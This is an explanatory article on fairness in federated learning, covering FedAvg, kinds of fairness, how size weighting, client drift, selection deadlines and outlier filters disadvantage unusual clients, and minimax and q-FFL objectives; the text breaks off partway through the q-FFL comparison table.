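# Fairness in Federated Learning

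## Federated learning and the meanings of fairness in it

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data from many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks, without the clients sharing that data. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the updated copy to a central server, which merges the copies into one. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. What people type and photograph is excellent training material for a keyboard or a photo app, but it is private and there is a lot of it. Google later used the technique in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple used it in its QuickType keyboard. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) also lists proposed uses in reinsurance,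 drug discovery and health records, where confidentiality or the law can keep organisations from pooling their data.

In standard federated learning, every client gets the same model, but clients hold different data, in different amounts. The model may therefore work badly for a phone whose owner speaks an unusual dialect. A bank that contributed most of the useful data may receive the same model as a bank that contributed almost none. The model may also turn women down for loans more often than men. All of these are called unfairness, but each affects a different party, and fixing one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

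### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$, the server holds the current model's parameters, a long list of numbers written $w_t$. It selects some clients and sends them $w_t$. Phones normally qualify only while they are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, so that the owner notices nothing. Each selected client adjusts the parameters to fit its own data and returns the result. The server averages these results to get $w_{t+1}$, and the next round begins. In 2019, Avent and colleagues estimated that a typical phone deployment uses 50 to 5,000 devices per round and runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

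The aim is to find the parameters $w$ that make this quantity as small as possible:

$$f(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k F_k(w),\qquad p_k=\frac{n_k}{n}$$

Here $K$ is the number of clients, $n_k$ is the number of examples that client $k$ holds (sentences, scans, loan records), and $n$ is the total over all clients. $F_k(w)$ is client $k$'s average loss, where the loss on an example measures how wrong the model's prediction is. The weight $p_k$ sets how much client $k$'s loss counts in $f$. With $p_k=n_k/n$, $f$ is the average loss over all $n$ examples. A hospital with 9,000 of 10,000 records then has a weight of 0.9, while a clinic with 100 has a weight of 0.01. This difference in weight is one reason the shared model can perform poorly for small clients.

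The standard method for minimising $f$ is federated averaging, or FedAvg, from the same paper by McMahan and colleagues. A selected client splits its data into batches of $B$ examples and, for each batch $b$, takes a small step that lowers the loss on that batch:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\nabla\ell(w;b)$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell(w;b)$ is the direction in which the loss on the batch rises fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step away from it. After $E$ passes over its data the client returns its parameters, $w^k_{t+1}$. The server then computes

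$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{\sum_{j\in S_t}n_j}\,w^k_{t+1}$$

where $S_t$ is the set of clients selected in round $t$, a random fraction $C$ of all $K$. (The original pseudocode has the sum running over all $K$ clients with weights $n_k/n$. Those weights add up to one only if everybody trains, so the version here rescales them to the clients that did.)

It helps to see when this matches ordinary training and when it doesn't. Suppose every client takes part and takes exactly one step, using all its data at once. Client $k$ returns $w_t-\eta\nabla F_k(w_t)$, and the weighted average comes to

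$$w_t-\eta\sum_{k}p_k\nabla F_k(w_t)=w_t-\eta\nabla f(w_t)$$

which is the very step that a single computer holding all the data would have taken. Federation costs nothing in that case, except time. One step per round means an enormous number of rounds, and on phones communication is the expensive part, so FedAvg has each client take many steps before it reports back. The equality then generally fails. Each copy drifts towards whatever suits its own client's data, and the average of the copies is no longer exactly a step down $f$. If the clients' data are alike, the copies drift in roughly the same direction and little harm follows.

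### Institutions and phones

Federations come in two main forms. In a cross-silo federation, the clients are organisations. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) puts their usual number at up to about a hundred, and there can be as few as two. In a cross-device federation, the clients are phones, watches or sensors, possibly millions of them. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) adds that each device may hold much less data than an organisation would.

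A hospital in a federation is identifiable, almost always online and able to take part in every round, so the server can keep a record of what it has done. A phone typically takes part at most once in training a given model, and the server has no identifier for selecting it again. Avent and colleagues expect 5% or more of the devices in a round to drop out before finishing. Any fairness method that depends on a client's history therefore suits a federation of hospitals much better than a federation of phones.

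The two settings also differ in whom the model affects. Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, point out that a phone user both supplies the data and lives with the resulting model. In a cross-silo federation, the client is a bank or hospital, but the model's decisions affect its customers or patients, who usually have no say in the federation. Fairness to clients can therefore mean fairness to people when the clients are phone users, but fairness to institutions in a cross-silo federation.

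The objective above assumes horizontal federated learning, in which all clients record the same kinds of information about different people. In vertical federated learning, clients hold different information about the same people, as a bank and a shop in the same town might about their shared customers. Vertical federated learning uses quite different training procedures, and most of the fairness questions below assume the horizontal case.

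### How clients' data differ

Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example is drawn independently from the same distribution. Client datasets are rarely IID, because each one reflects a particular user, place or institution.

The simplest difference between clients is how much data they have, since some people type on their phones all day and others hardly ever do. Datasets of unequal size can still come from the same distribution, and McMahan and colleagues list "unbalanced" data separately, but Avent and colleagues classify it as non-IID. Clients can also differ in their labels, meaning how often each correct answer occurs. A photo app's users in Australia will have pictures of kangaroos, and users elsewhere will have very few. Features can differ even when the label is the same, as when two people write the same word with a different slant and stroke width.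 Clients can also differ in the demographics of the people in their data. Which hospital people attend can correlate with their ethnicity or income, so one hospital's records may contain many patients from a group that another hospital rarely sees.

The same input can also have different right answers for different clients. For example, the word most likely to follow a given phrase depends on the region and the person. A single model that sees only the phrase will be wrong for some clients, however carefully the averaging is done. Avent and colleagues suggest that some form of personalisation, in which clients end up with different models, may then be essential.

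### Three kinds of fairness, and who is wronged

Performance fairness means that the shared model works about equally well for all clients, or as well as possible for the worst-served clients. *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (Li, Sanjabi et al., 2019) introduced the usual definition of the equal-service version. Let $a_k$ be the model's accuracy on client $k$'s test data. One model is fairer than another if its accuracies $a_1,\dots,a_m$ across the $m$ clients are more uniform, which in practice mostly means lower variance. The definition does not require identical accuracy, since some clients' data are harder to predict.

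Judged by uniformity alone, accuracies of 60%, 60% and 60% are fairer than 90%, 90% and 60%, even though no client is better off. Li and colleagues guard against this by asking for more uniformity at the same or a similar average accuracy. The definition based on the worst-served client doesn't reward lowering the other clients' accuracy, but it also ignores differences between clients above the minimum. A failure of performance fairness wrongs the client with the poor model and anyone who depends on that client's predictions.

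Lyu, Xu and Wang (2020), in *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning*, define collaborative fairness as giving better models to clients that contribute more, and they measure it by the correlation between clients' contributions and their models' final accuracies. Their motivating example is a group of banks building a credit score model for small businesses. The large banks have more data, and they may lose customers to the small banks if they share what they have learned from it on equal terms. A client can also free-ride, taking the shared model while contributing little or nothing. Collaborative fairness is meant to protect clients that give more than they get back, but a bad measure of contribution can wrong other clients. A small hospital with rare and valuable cases, for example, could look like a poor contributor and receive a worse model.

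These two ideals conflict. Equal accuracy for all clients is nearly the definition of success for performance fairness, but under Lyu and colleagues' definition it is a failure whenever contributions differ. Rewarding clients with money instead of model quality eases the conflict where somebody is willing to pay.

Group fairness concerns people, whichever client they belong to. It requires that predictions or errors do not differ between groups defined by a sensitive attribute such as sex, race or age. Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, use two common measures. Write $\hat Y=1$ for a favourable prediction (the loan is granted), $Y$ for the true outcome (1 if the applicant would repay, 0 if not) and $A$ for the sensitive attribute, with $a$ and $a'$ standing for any two groups. The demographic parity gap is

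$$\Delta^{DP}=\max_{a,a'}\left|\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)-\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid A=a')\right|$$

and the equalised odds gap is

$$\Delta^{EO}=\max_{a,a',y}\left|\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid A=a,Y=y)-\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid A=a',Y=y)\right|$$

The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in how often they get the favourable prediction. The equalised odds gap is found by calculating this difference separately among people who would repay (the true positive rate, $y=1$) and people who would not (the false positive rate, $y=0$), then taking the larger of the two. Both gaps are ideally zero.

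In a hypothetical example, 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 70 of the men and 50 of the women would repay. A model approves 56 of the 70 men who would repay and 6 of the 30 who would not. It approves 35 of the 50 women who would repay and 8 of the 50 who would not. In total it approves 62 men and 43 women, so the demographic parity gap is 0.19. The true positive rates are 80% for men and 70% for women, and the false positive rates are 20% and 16%, so the equalised odds gap is 0.10. A perfect model would approve exactly the people who would repay. Its equalised odds gap would be zero, but its demographic parity gap would be slightly larger, at 0.20.

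*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), which introduced equalised odds, lists as an advantage of the criterion that a perfectly accurate predictor always satisfies it. But this argument is only as good as the recorded outcomes. If past discrimination has shaped who managed to repay, a model can reproduce that history with an equalised odds gap of zero. Anyone worried about this has a reason to consider demographic parity instead.

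Either gap can be measured within one client's population (local group fairness) or across all the clients' populations together (global group fairness). Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) stress in *FedFACT* that a model can satisfy one without the other. A gap of either kind wrongs the members of the disadvantaged group, and performance fairness does not protect them. A diagnostic model could be 85% accurate at every hospital in a federation and still miss the disease more often in women than in men at each one.

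Taik and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on fairness in federated learning and criticized several for not specifying whether fairness was meant to protect institutions or individual users. This omission is easy to overlook because "client" can refer to a whole hospital, even though the model's errors affect its patients.

Researchers have named several other notions of fairness, the most common being participation fairness, which concerns which clients are selected to train. Mukhtiar, Mahmood and Sheng (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, take it to mean an equal opportunity to take part rather than an equal probability of selection. Participation fairness matters partly for its own sake and partly because a client that never trains has no direct influence on the model.

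### What changes when nobody holds all the data

Discrimination by trained models is an old problem and has well-developed remedies in centralised training, where one party holds all the data. Developers can correct the training data, add a fairness constraint during training, or adjust the predictions afterwards. According to Zhang and colleagues, these methods need the full dataset. A client can still apply them to its own records, but this addresses only disparities at that client.

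In a federation no one has the full dataset. The European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), a data protection briefing, notes that no one can compare one client's data with another's or check the quality of the whole, so clients have to do such checks locally and coordinate them. Often the server cannot inspect individual updates either, because many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that reveals only the combined update. This protects privacy but makes it harder to tell which client is responsible for what.

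The server may also not know anybody's sex, race or age, and sometimes the clients don't either. There is little reason for a phone keyboard to record its user's ethnicity, and Avent and colleagues observe that the assumption of one person per device is often wrong, especially outside Western countries. Without the attribute $A$, nobody can directly compute or close either of the gaps above.

Clients can also leave. Phones drop out when their battery dies or they lose their connection. Institutions can leave because they decide the arrangement is a bad one, and Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness*, warn that unfair treatment creates distrust that discourages participation. A departing client takes its data with it, so the model may also get worse for the clients that stay.

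The deepest difference between federated learning and ordinary training is probably that the clients have claims of their own. They supply data and computing time, and they usually intend to use the model on their own users or patients, so each can ask whether the model works for it and whether it got a fair return. When a single company trains on data it already owns, nobody is in a position to ask these questions. Pooling the clients' data would not remove them, since three banks that put their records in one warehouse could still disagree over who should benefit.

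Federation can also help fairness. United States law restricts the sharing of medical and student records, so many models have been trained on data from a single institution, with whatever gaps its population has. Training across institutions without moving the records could include people whom any one institution rarely sees.

### Two baselines

Researchers use two baselines to judge how well a client fares under federated learning. In standalone training, each client trains only on its own data. *Towards Fair and Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Models* (2019) notes that the resulting model may fail on unseen data. In centralised training, one model learns from all the clients' pooled data.

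Chang and Shokri make the first comparison with two numbers for each client. Let $w$ be the shared model, $v_k$ client $k$'s standalone model and $D_k$ the client's own population. The benefit in accuracy is $\mathrm{Acc}(w,D_k)-\mathrm{Acc}(v_k,D_k)$. The benefit in group fairness is $\Delta(v_k,D_k)-\Delta(w,D_k)$, where $\Delta$ is either gap. The order is reversed because a smaller gap is better. One benefit can be positive for a client while the other is negative.

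The standalone baseline shows whether a client is better off for having joined the federation. The centralised baseline helps to locate the cause of a problem. If a model trained on the pooled records treats women just as badly as the federated model does, the records are the likely source; if only the federated model does so, the federated procedure is suspect. Outside research, the centralised baseline is usually unavailable, because the clients federated when they could not or would not pool their data. Researchers can compute it because they divide data they already hold among simulated clients. A hospital deciding whether to stay in a federation can compute the standalone baseline on its own.

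## How the shared model comes to favour some clients

FedAvg can favour some clients at almost every step of a round. The server weights updates by dataset size, selects some clients more often than others and may close the round before slow devices finish. Clients with more data also take more training steps. If the server screens updates for attacks, it may discard an unusual update from an honest client. These effects matter most for clients whose data differ from everyone else's.

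Suppose three hospitals train a model with a single parameter $w$. Hospital A holds 8,000 records, B holds 1,500 and C holds 500. The best value of $w$ is 10 for A, 12 for B and 20 for C, perhaps because C treats an unusual population. Each hospital's loss is the squared distance between $w$ and its own best value. FedAvg's objective is then

$$f(w)=0.8(w-10)^2+0.15(w-12)^2+0.05(w-20)^2$$

which is smallest at the weighted average of the best values, $w=10.8$. The losses there are 0.64 for A, 1.44 for B and 84.64 for C. With equal weights the minimum moves to 14, and the losses become 16, 4 and 36. C's loss falls by more than half, but the average loss per record triples, from 4.96 to 15.2, because most of the records are A's.

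### Size and mismatch

C is both small and unusual. To separate the two effects, let $\theta_k$ be client $k$'s best value, $p_k$ its weight and $m_k$ the weighted average of the other clients' best values. At the minimum of the objective, client $k$'s loss is

$$F_k=(1-p_k)^2\,(m_k-\theta_k)^2$$

The first factor depends on the client's share of the data, and the second on how far its best value is from those of the other clients. For C they are $0.95^2$ and about $9.68^2$, which multiply to 84.64. If all three best values were 10, the second factor would be zero for every hospital, and the model would settle at 10 whatever the sizes. Differences in best values cause losses even when the hospitals are the same size. Three equally large hospitals with best values of 10, 12 and 20 would have losses of 16, 4 and 36. Size mostly determines how the losses from this mismatch are distributed among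 the hospitals.

So in this simple setting, size weighting poses little risk to a clinic with 100 ordinary patients. The clients at risk are those that have few records and whose records are unlike any other client's. In real training, a small dataset also gives a noisier estimate of the best value, so a small client can look unusual by chance.

### Several local steps

Clients' copies of the model move apart between averages, which *FedeRage* (Rahimi and Kalogerias, 2026) calls client drift. If the three hospitals all take the same number of steps, the average still settles at 10.8 despite the drift, because their losses have the same shape. But FedAvg has each client make a fixed number of passes over its data, so clients with more data take more steps. With batches of 100 records, one pass is 80 steps for A, 15 for B and 5 for C.

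Each step closes the same fraction of the remaining distance to the hospital's own best value. A's copy therefore travels a long way in each round while C's hardly moves. If the steps are small, a hospital's pull on the average is roughly its weight times its number of steps. Size then counts twice, and the effective weights are proportional to $n_k^2$:

$$w\approx\frac{8000^2\cdot 10+1500^2\cdot 12+500^2\cdot 20}{8000^2+1500^2+500^2}\approx 10.1$$

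FedAvg now misses the minimum of its own objective, and C's loss rises to about 98. A hospital's size affects both its weight in the average and the number of steps it takes. Giving the hospitals equal weights in the average removes only the first effect, so the effective weights become proportional to $n_k$ and the model goes back to about 10.8. To reach 14, the hospitals would also have to take equal numbers of steps.

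An experiment with real medical recordings seems to have had a very similar outcome. Baykara, Pandey and colleagues (*Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets*, 2025) treated four public collections of brain recordings as four hospitals and trained a model to recognise the hour before a seizure. The largest collection, CHB-MIT, supplied about three quarters of the examples. They compared averaging by size, averaging with equal weights, and a scheme in which every hospital trains on 10,000 randomly drawn examples per pass. The table gives the percentage accuracy on each hospital's own test data, with training on pooled data for comparison.

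| Hospital (number of examples) | Size weights | Equal weights | 10,000 examples each | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHB-MIT, mostly children (2.76 million) | 89.0 | 82.6 | 81.5 | 82.7 |
| Siena, adults (364,000) | 58.9 | 68.5 | 76.6 | 75.8 |
| NCH, mostly children in sleep studies (276,000) | 50.6 | 55.4 | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| Helsinki, newborns (202,000) | 50.8 | 53.8 | 81.7 | 91.9 |

When hospitals were weighted by dataset size, the model did no better than chance for Helsinki and NCH, although its accuracy on the combined test data was 80.8%. Weighting the hospitals equally barely helped either one, probably because CHB-MIT was still taking nearly 14 times as many training steps per round as Helsinki. Once every hospital trained on the same number of examples, Helsinki gained another 28 percentage points.

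Equal step counts were not enough, though. When Baykara and colleagues raised the count from 10,000 to 40,000 examples per hospital, Helsinki's accuracy fell to 69.8%, as one would expect if the copies drift further apart between averages. At 1,000 examples it was 64.3%, probably because that was too little training. With the best setting, CHB-MIT scored 7.5 points lower than with size weights. The pooled model also did well at Helsinki, which suggests that the federated procedure, rather than the newborns' recordings, was the main cause of Helsinki's low accuracy.

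Several methods correct drift. As Rahimi and Kalogerias describe them, FedNova scales each client's contribution according to how much local training it did, FedProx adds a penalty when a client's copy moves far from the shared model, and SCAFFOLD adjusts each client's steps towards the direction of the whole federation, which takes about twice the communication. In the three-hospital example, FedNova's correction would take the model from 10.1 back to 10.8. C's loss would still be 84.64, because 10.8 is the value that minimises the objective. Lowering C's loss further requires a different objective, such as one that gives more weight to clients with high losses.

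### How large the gaps become

The most studied kind of mismatch is label skew, in which clients hold different proportions of each label. Researchers usually simulate it by dividing a public dataset among clients in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. The distribution's parameter $\alpha$ controls the skew. At $\alpha = 0.1$, many clients have data almost entirely from one or two labels, while at $\alpha = 5$ the clients are fairly alike.

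Naseer and Shoaib (2026) divided AG News, a dataset of news stories on four topics, among ten clients in *When More Parameters Hurt*. At $\alpha=0.1$, the smallest client had 118 stories and the largest had 34,742. TextCNN, a small text classifier, reached an average accuracy of 86.6% but only 54.5% for the worst client. DistilBERT, a compact language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia, did worse, with an average of 80.8% and 30.7% for the worst client. On Sentiment140, a collection of tweets, DistilBERT did better for the worst client, with 18.6% accuracy compared with 0% for TextCNN. Pretraining therefore does not reliably protect the worst-served client.

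Naseer and Shoaib also report that DistilBERT's gap disappears at $\alpha=1$. But they test each client on all the test stories from the topics it holds, and at $\alpha=1$ practically every client holds all four. These clients are all tested on the same stories, so a single shared model must score the same for each. TextCNN still shows a gap of 5.6 points on the same division of the data, which suggests that the two models were somehow tested differently. For this reason, and because the study used only one random division, its ranking of the two models is less reliable than its finding that very skewed data can leave a client with a useless model even when the average score is respectable.

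They then tried giving small clients more weight than large ones when averaging DistilBERT's trainable parameters. After 20 rounds, the worst client's accuracy was 20.5% under ordinary FedAvg, 19.6% when the smallest client had about 1.8 times the weight of the largest, and 17.4% when it had about 17 times the weight. Naseer and Shoaib suggest that the majority's training had already shaped the model in a way that conflicted with the minority's updates. A simpler possibility is that updates learned from 118 stories are too noisy to justify so much weight. In a model with one parameter, moving weight to C always brings $w$ closer to C's best value, but in a neural network, giving a client more weight doesn't guarantee that the model will fit that client better.

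Feature shift, where clients' inputs look different but the answers mean the same, produces gaps of similar size. In *Rethinking Model Aggregation for Federated Learning with Domain Skew*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave each client pictures from a single source or style and had every client train in every round. On Office-Caltech-10, which shows the same ten kinds of object in four sources, FedAvg was 83.1% accurate on webcam pictures and 44.7% on pictures from a DSLR camera. Its accuracy on PACS ranged from 69.4% on cartoons to 49.9% on art paintings, and on part of DomainNet from 75.1% on real photographs to 51.0% on sketches. On Digits, *Domain-Skewed Federated Learning with Feature Decoupling and Calibration* (2026) reports FedAvg accuracies of 96.0%, 89.8%, 88.0% and 51.1% across the four domains.

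A low score could simply mean that a domain is hard. Wu and colleagues have evidence against this for the DSLR pictures. They fixed the part of a network that turns pictures into features and changed only how the final layer learned to classify them. When the clients trained that layer separately and the server averaged it, accuracy on DSLR pictures was 36.7%. When the server trained it on features that the clients uploaded, accuracy was 76.7%, with almost no change in the other three domains. Most of the gap came from how the federation learned the final layer. (The remedy has a price, since uploaded features reveal more about the pictures than ordinary updates might.)

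Federation can help the weakest clients. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) found that 24 of 25 health centres did better with federated than with standalone training, and that the centres with the poorest standalone models tended to gain most (a correlation of −0.74). But each centre received a personalised model, so the result does not show that a single shared model would have served them all.

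### Selection and deadlines

A client also loses influence if it rarely takes part in training, much as it would if it had little data. Rahimi and Kalogerias proved that if the server averages whatever updates arrive, it minimises an objective that weights clients by how often they take part. The proof covers convex losses, which have no misleading local minima. If A, B and C were phones with equally large datasets that joined in the ratio 16 to 3 to 1, the model would again settle near 10.8.

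In one set of experiments, 30 clients each held pictures from at most two classes, and three clients with the rarest classes seldom took part. SCAFFOLD, which corrects for client drift, had adequate average accuracy but was much less accurate for those three. This is to be expected, since correcting drift does not help clients that seldom take part.

Phones are often absent because they are slow. A round can only finish once the server has enough updates, so a few slow devices, known as stragglers, can hold up the rest. The usual remedy is over-selection. *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* (2021) describes a typical case in which the server selects 1,300 phones, waits for the fastest 1,000 and discards the work of the others. Over many rounds, this can shut some clients out. In experiments with over-selection, *FederatedScope* (2022) found clients that had never contributed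 to the model.

*Papaya* (2021), which describes a production system built at Facebook, measures the harm most clearly. The slowest clients there often had the most training examples, so over-selection removed the heaviest users. Model quality fell by 6% overall and by 50% for clients with many examples. Waiting for every client avoided this bias but made training ten times slower. The result also shows that deadlines and size weighting can favour different clients, since a large dataset gives a phone more weight but makes it more likely to miss the deadline.

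More recent tests show the same pattern of small average losses and larger losses for particular clients. In *DisAgg* (2026), dropping the slowest 10% of 100 clients, those on 3G connections, made training much faster and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, by about 1.5%. That figure is an average, so it shows little about how the clients on 3G fared. *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction* (2026) compared tiers of phones in a model that predicts where users will go next. Leaving low-end phones out of training hardly changed accuracy, but it lowered the fairness score by 16.23% and widened the gaps between all the tiers.

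Asynchronous training avoids deadlines because the server uses each update when it arrives. *Papaya* and *FederatedScope* both found that this removed the bias of over-selection. *Empirical Analysis of Asynchronous Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Devices* (2025) found a different bias, towards high-end devices, which supplied 62.1% of the updates at one setting and 80.2% at another that made training converge faster. At the second setting, the two lowest tiers supplied only 6.3% and 4.5%, and their accuracy suffered. These findings are probably compatible. In a population of millions, another phone takes over when a fast phone finishes its turn, whereas in a small, fixed group the fast phone starts again immediately. In the small group, the server also discounts updates from slow devices because they are based on an old version of the model.

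One type of deadline lets the server keep part of a slow client's work. *Adaptive Deadline and Batch Layered Synchronized Federated Learning* (2025) builds on a method in which a client that runs out of time still contributes the network layers it has finished. The slow client then has some influence in every round, though less than a fast one.

Missing training rounds, like having a small dataset, does lasting harm to a client only if its data differ from the data of the clients that take part. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) concludes that low participation slows training but does not by itself explain differences in accuracy between experiments.

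### Guaranteeing a minimum of participation

The server can also guarantee every client a minimum share of the rounds. Marnissi, EL Hammouti and Bergou (2025), in *FairEnergy*, do this with a running record of each device's participation:

$$q_i^{r}=\rho\,q_i^{r-1}+(1-\rho)\,x_i^{r}$$

Here $x_i^r$ is 1 if device $i$ trains in round $r$ and 0 otherwise, and $\rho$ sets how slowly old rounds fade from the device's record, $q_i^r$. The rule requires this record to stay at or above a minimum, $\pi_{\min}$. In each round, the server compares the energy and bandwidth a device would use with the expected usefulness of its update plus a bonus. The bonus grows while the device's record is below the minimum, until it is large enough for the server to select the device.

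Marnissi and colleagues used $\rho=0.6$ and $\pi_{\min}=0.2$, which is stricter than requiring each device to train one round in five. The record loses 40% of its value in each missed round, so even a device that trains every third round would drop to about 0.18, below the minimum, just before its turn. In a simulation with 50 devices, every device took part between 401 and 413 times. When the server chose the most useful updates, participation ranged from 50 to 697. Random selection gave a fairly even 369 to 423, so the guarantee matters mainly when the server would otherwise favour some devices.

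Guaranteeing slow phones a share of the rounds makes the average round longer, by an amount that depends as much on scheduling as on the size of the guarantee. Suppose that fast phones need one minute per round, slow phones need ten, and each slow phone must join a fifth of the rounds. If all the slow phones join the same rounds, the average round takes $0.8\times1+0.2\times10=2.8$ minutes. If they take turns, so that every round includes at least one of them, every round takes ten minutes.

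There is less published evidence on how much fairer selection reduces accuracy or efficiency. FairEnergy was about as accurate in each round as choosing the most useful updates, but Marnissi and colleagues did not run it without the guarantee, so the guarantee's own effect is unknown. *Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning* (2021), an earlier survey, cites two studies in which fairer selection improved final accuracy but made training less efficient. *Edge AI in Highly Volatile Environments* (2025) compared selection strategies on three image datasets and found that participation could become much more equal without a prohibitive loss of accuracy or speed.

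Other rules let the operator set the trade-off directly. Mukhtiar and colleagues describe RBCS-F, which minimises the time spent exchanging models while meeting a long-term participation requirement. A penalty factor sets how much speed to give up for that requirement. They also describe FairFedCS, which considers clients' reputations but sets no minimum, so a client with a bad record can recover.

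Equal participation may not be the right target. *Emulating Full Participation* (2024) argues that only clients with similar data need similar chances of selection, because uniform selection ignores what each client's data add. Participation also doesn't guarantee a good model, since Hospital C takes part in every round of the example and still has a loss of 84.64.

### Filters that discard unusual updates

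Some clients send harmful updates, through malice or malfunction, and plain averaging does not protect against them. If C sent 1,000 instead of 20, the average would rise to 59.8, and every hospital's loss would exceed 1,500. Many defences therefore look for updates that are far from the rest. Krum, a well-known defence, selects the update closest to its neighbours.

Now suppose that all three hospitals are honest and return 10, 12 and 20, and that the server discards the value furthest from the median, which is C's. The model moves to about 10.3, and C's loss rises from 84.64 to about 94. The increase is modest only because C had little influence to begin with. The filter appears to have worked very well, because the average loss over the clients the server still counts falls from 4.96 to 0.53.

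The filter makes this mistake because the server sees updates, not records, so it can't tell a 20 that comes from rare patients from a 20 sent by an attacker. *SpectralKrum* (2025) explains that most guarantees for such defences assume that honest updates cluster tightly around a common average. This assumption fails when, for example, a hospital's scans reflect its regional population. Honest updates may then form several groups, and an attacker who sends an update between the groups can look more typical than any honest client. *ProDiGy* (2025) found that techniques that strengthened defences on IID data did not do so consistently when honest clients' data differed.

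Slow clients can also be mistaken for attackers. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that some attackers deliberately delay their updates, and that a server can respond by giving less weight to clients that are often late, or by removing them. An old phone on a poor connection may also be late often, so the server may treat it the same way.

Taik and colleagues call the misidentification of honest clients a common risk, but they give no rate for it. A single rate would be hard to generalise because it depends on how different the honest clients are and how strict the filter is. A useful test would report the share of honest clients that the filter excludes, with separate figures for clients with typical and unusual data. Besides worsening the model, misidentification can damage a client's reputation, lose it payments and exclude it from later projects,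 according to Taik and colleagues.

Still, removing the defences would be a mistake in any federation that cannot trust its members, because a model reduced to guessing is no use to any client, including those with rare data. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) tested defences on CIFAR-100, where guessing at random among 100 classes gives 1% accuracy. When attackers trained on false labels, accuracy under some existing defences fell to about that level. FedLAW, which learns how much weight to give each client, was 42.3% accurate with 10% of clients malicious and 37.5% with 40%. When honest clients' data differed more, these figures dropped to 32.1% and 21.5%.

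A server can also limit how far any one client moves the average, rather than discarding its update. If the server in the example treats any value more than 5 from the median as if it were exactly 5 away, C's 20 counts as 17 and the model settles at 10.65. C's loss is then about 87, compared with 84.64 with no defence and 94 when C is excluded. An attacker in C's place who sent 1,000 would also move the model only to 10.65. In a cross-silo federation, the server's operator also knows which hospital sent the odd update and can ask about its patients before excluding it.

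## Training methods that even out accuracy across clients

In the three-hospital example, a new objective could bring Hospital C's loss below 84.64. With a single shared model, lowering C's loss means raising the loss for Hospital A, which holds 80% of the records, so choosing an objective also means deciding how much worse the model should do for A. Methods that give clients different models avoid much of this conflict.

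### Minimising the highest loss

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, doubted that clients should be weighted by dataset size. This weighting makes sense if the model will serve people in the same proportions as the training data, but which phones train depends on which are connected and charging. In one of their examples, most of the data come from expensive phones, and 70% of the owners of those phones are technical users. Most of the people who will use the model own other phones, and only 5% of the people who own those are technical users.

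Since nobody knows the right proportions in advance, agnostic federated learning (AFL) minimises the loss under the worst possible ones:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\mu}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu_k F_k(w)$$

The weights $\mu_k$ can be any non-negative values that add up to one. The worst choice puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss, so training against the worst choice means minimizing the highest client loss (a minimax objective).

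In the three-hospital example, the minimax solution is $w=15$. C has the highest loss when $w$ is below 15, and A does when $w$ is above 15. At 15, A and C both have a loss of 25 and B has a loss of 9, so the average loss cannot exceed 25 for any mixture of the three hospitals' patients. At $w=10.8$, it can be as high as 84.64.

Mohri and colleagues find the solution with an algorithm that works like a game between two players. In each step, one player adjusts the model slightly to reduce the weighted loss. The other raises each client's weight in proportion to its loss, then adjusts the weights so that they again add up to one. The final model is the average of the models from all steps. For the hospitals, the weights settle at one half each for A and C and zero for B. C then has ten times the weight its share of the records would give it.

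The tests used two or three large blocks of data rather than many clients. On Adult, a US census dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000, one block held 413 people with doctorates and the other 32,148 people without. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 71.5% for people with doctorates and fell from 82.2% to 80.2% for everyone else. For a language model trained on documents and conversations, perplexity (lower is better) improved from 97.0 to 86.3 on documents but worsened from 62.5 to 78.5 on conversations. On pictures of clothing, though, accuracy on shirts, the hardest class, rose from 71.2% to 74.5% with no loss in overall accuracy.

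AFL can fit noise and do badly on new data when the worst-served client has few records, because that client's measured loss may be a poor guide to its true loss (Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues, *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning*, 2022). According to *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021), AFL's theoretical guarantee also depends on the client with the fewest examples. A phone typically has only a few hundred, so that paper applies the minimax objective to groups of clients instead.

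### Between the average and the worst case

q-FFL (q-fair federated learning), which Li and colleagues proposed together with their definition of performance fairness, has a setting for how much the high losses count:

$$f_q(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_k}{q+1}F_k(w)^{q+1}$$

The gradient of $f_q$ is $\sum_k p_kF_k(w)^q\,\nabla F_k(w)$, so client $k$'s effective weight is $p_kF_k^q$. When $q=0$, $f_q$ is FedAvg's objective, and as $q$ grows, the solution approaches AFL's. Network engineers use a similar formula to divide bandwidth among users.

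| Objective | $w$ | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss | Mean per record | Mean per hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg ($q=0$) | 10.80 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 84.6 | 5.0 | 28.9 |
| q-FFL, $q=1$ | 12.84 | 8.1 | 0.7 | 51.3 | 9.1 | 20.0 |
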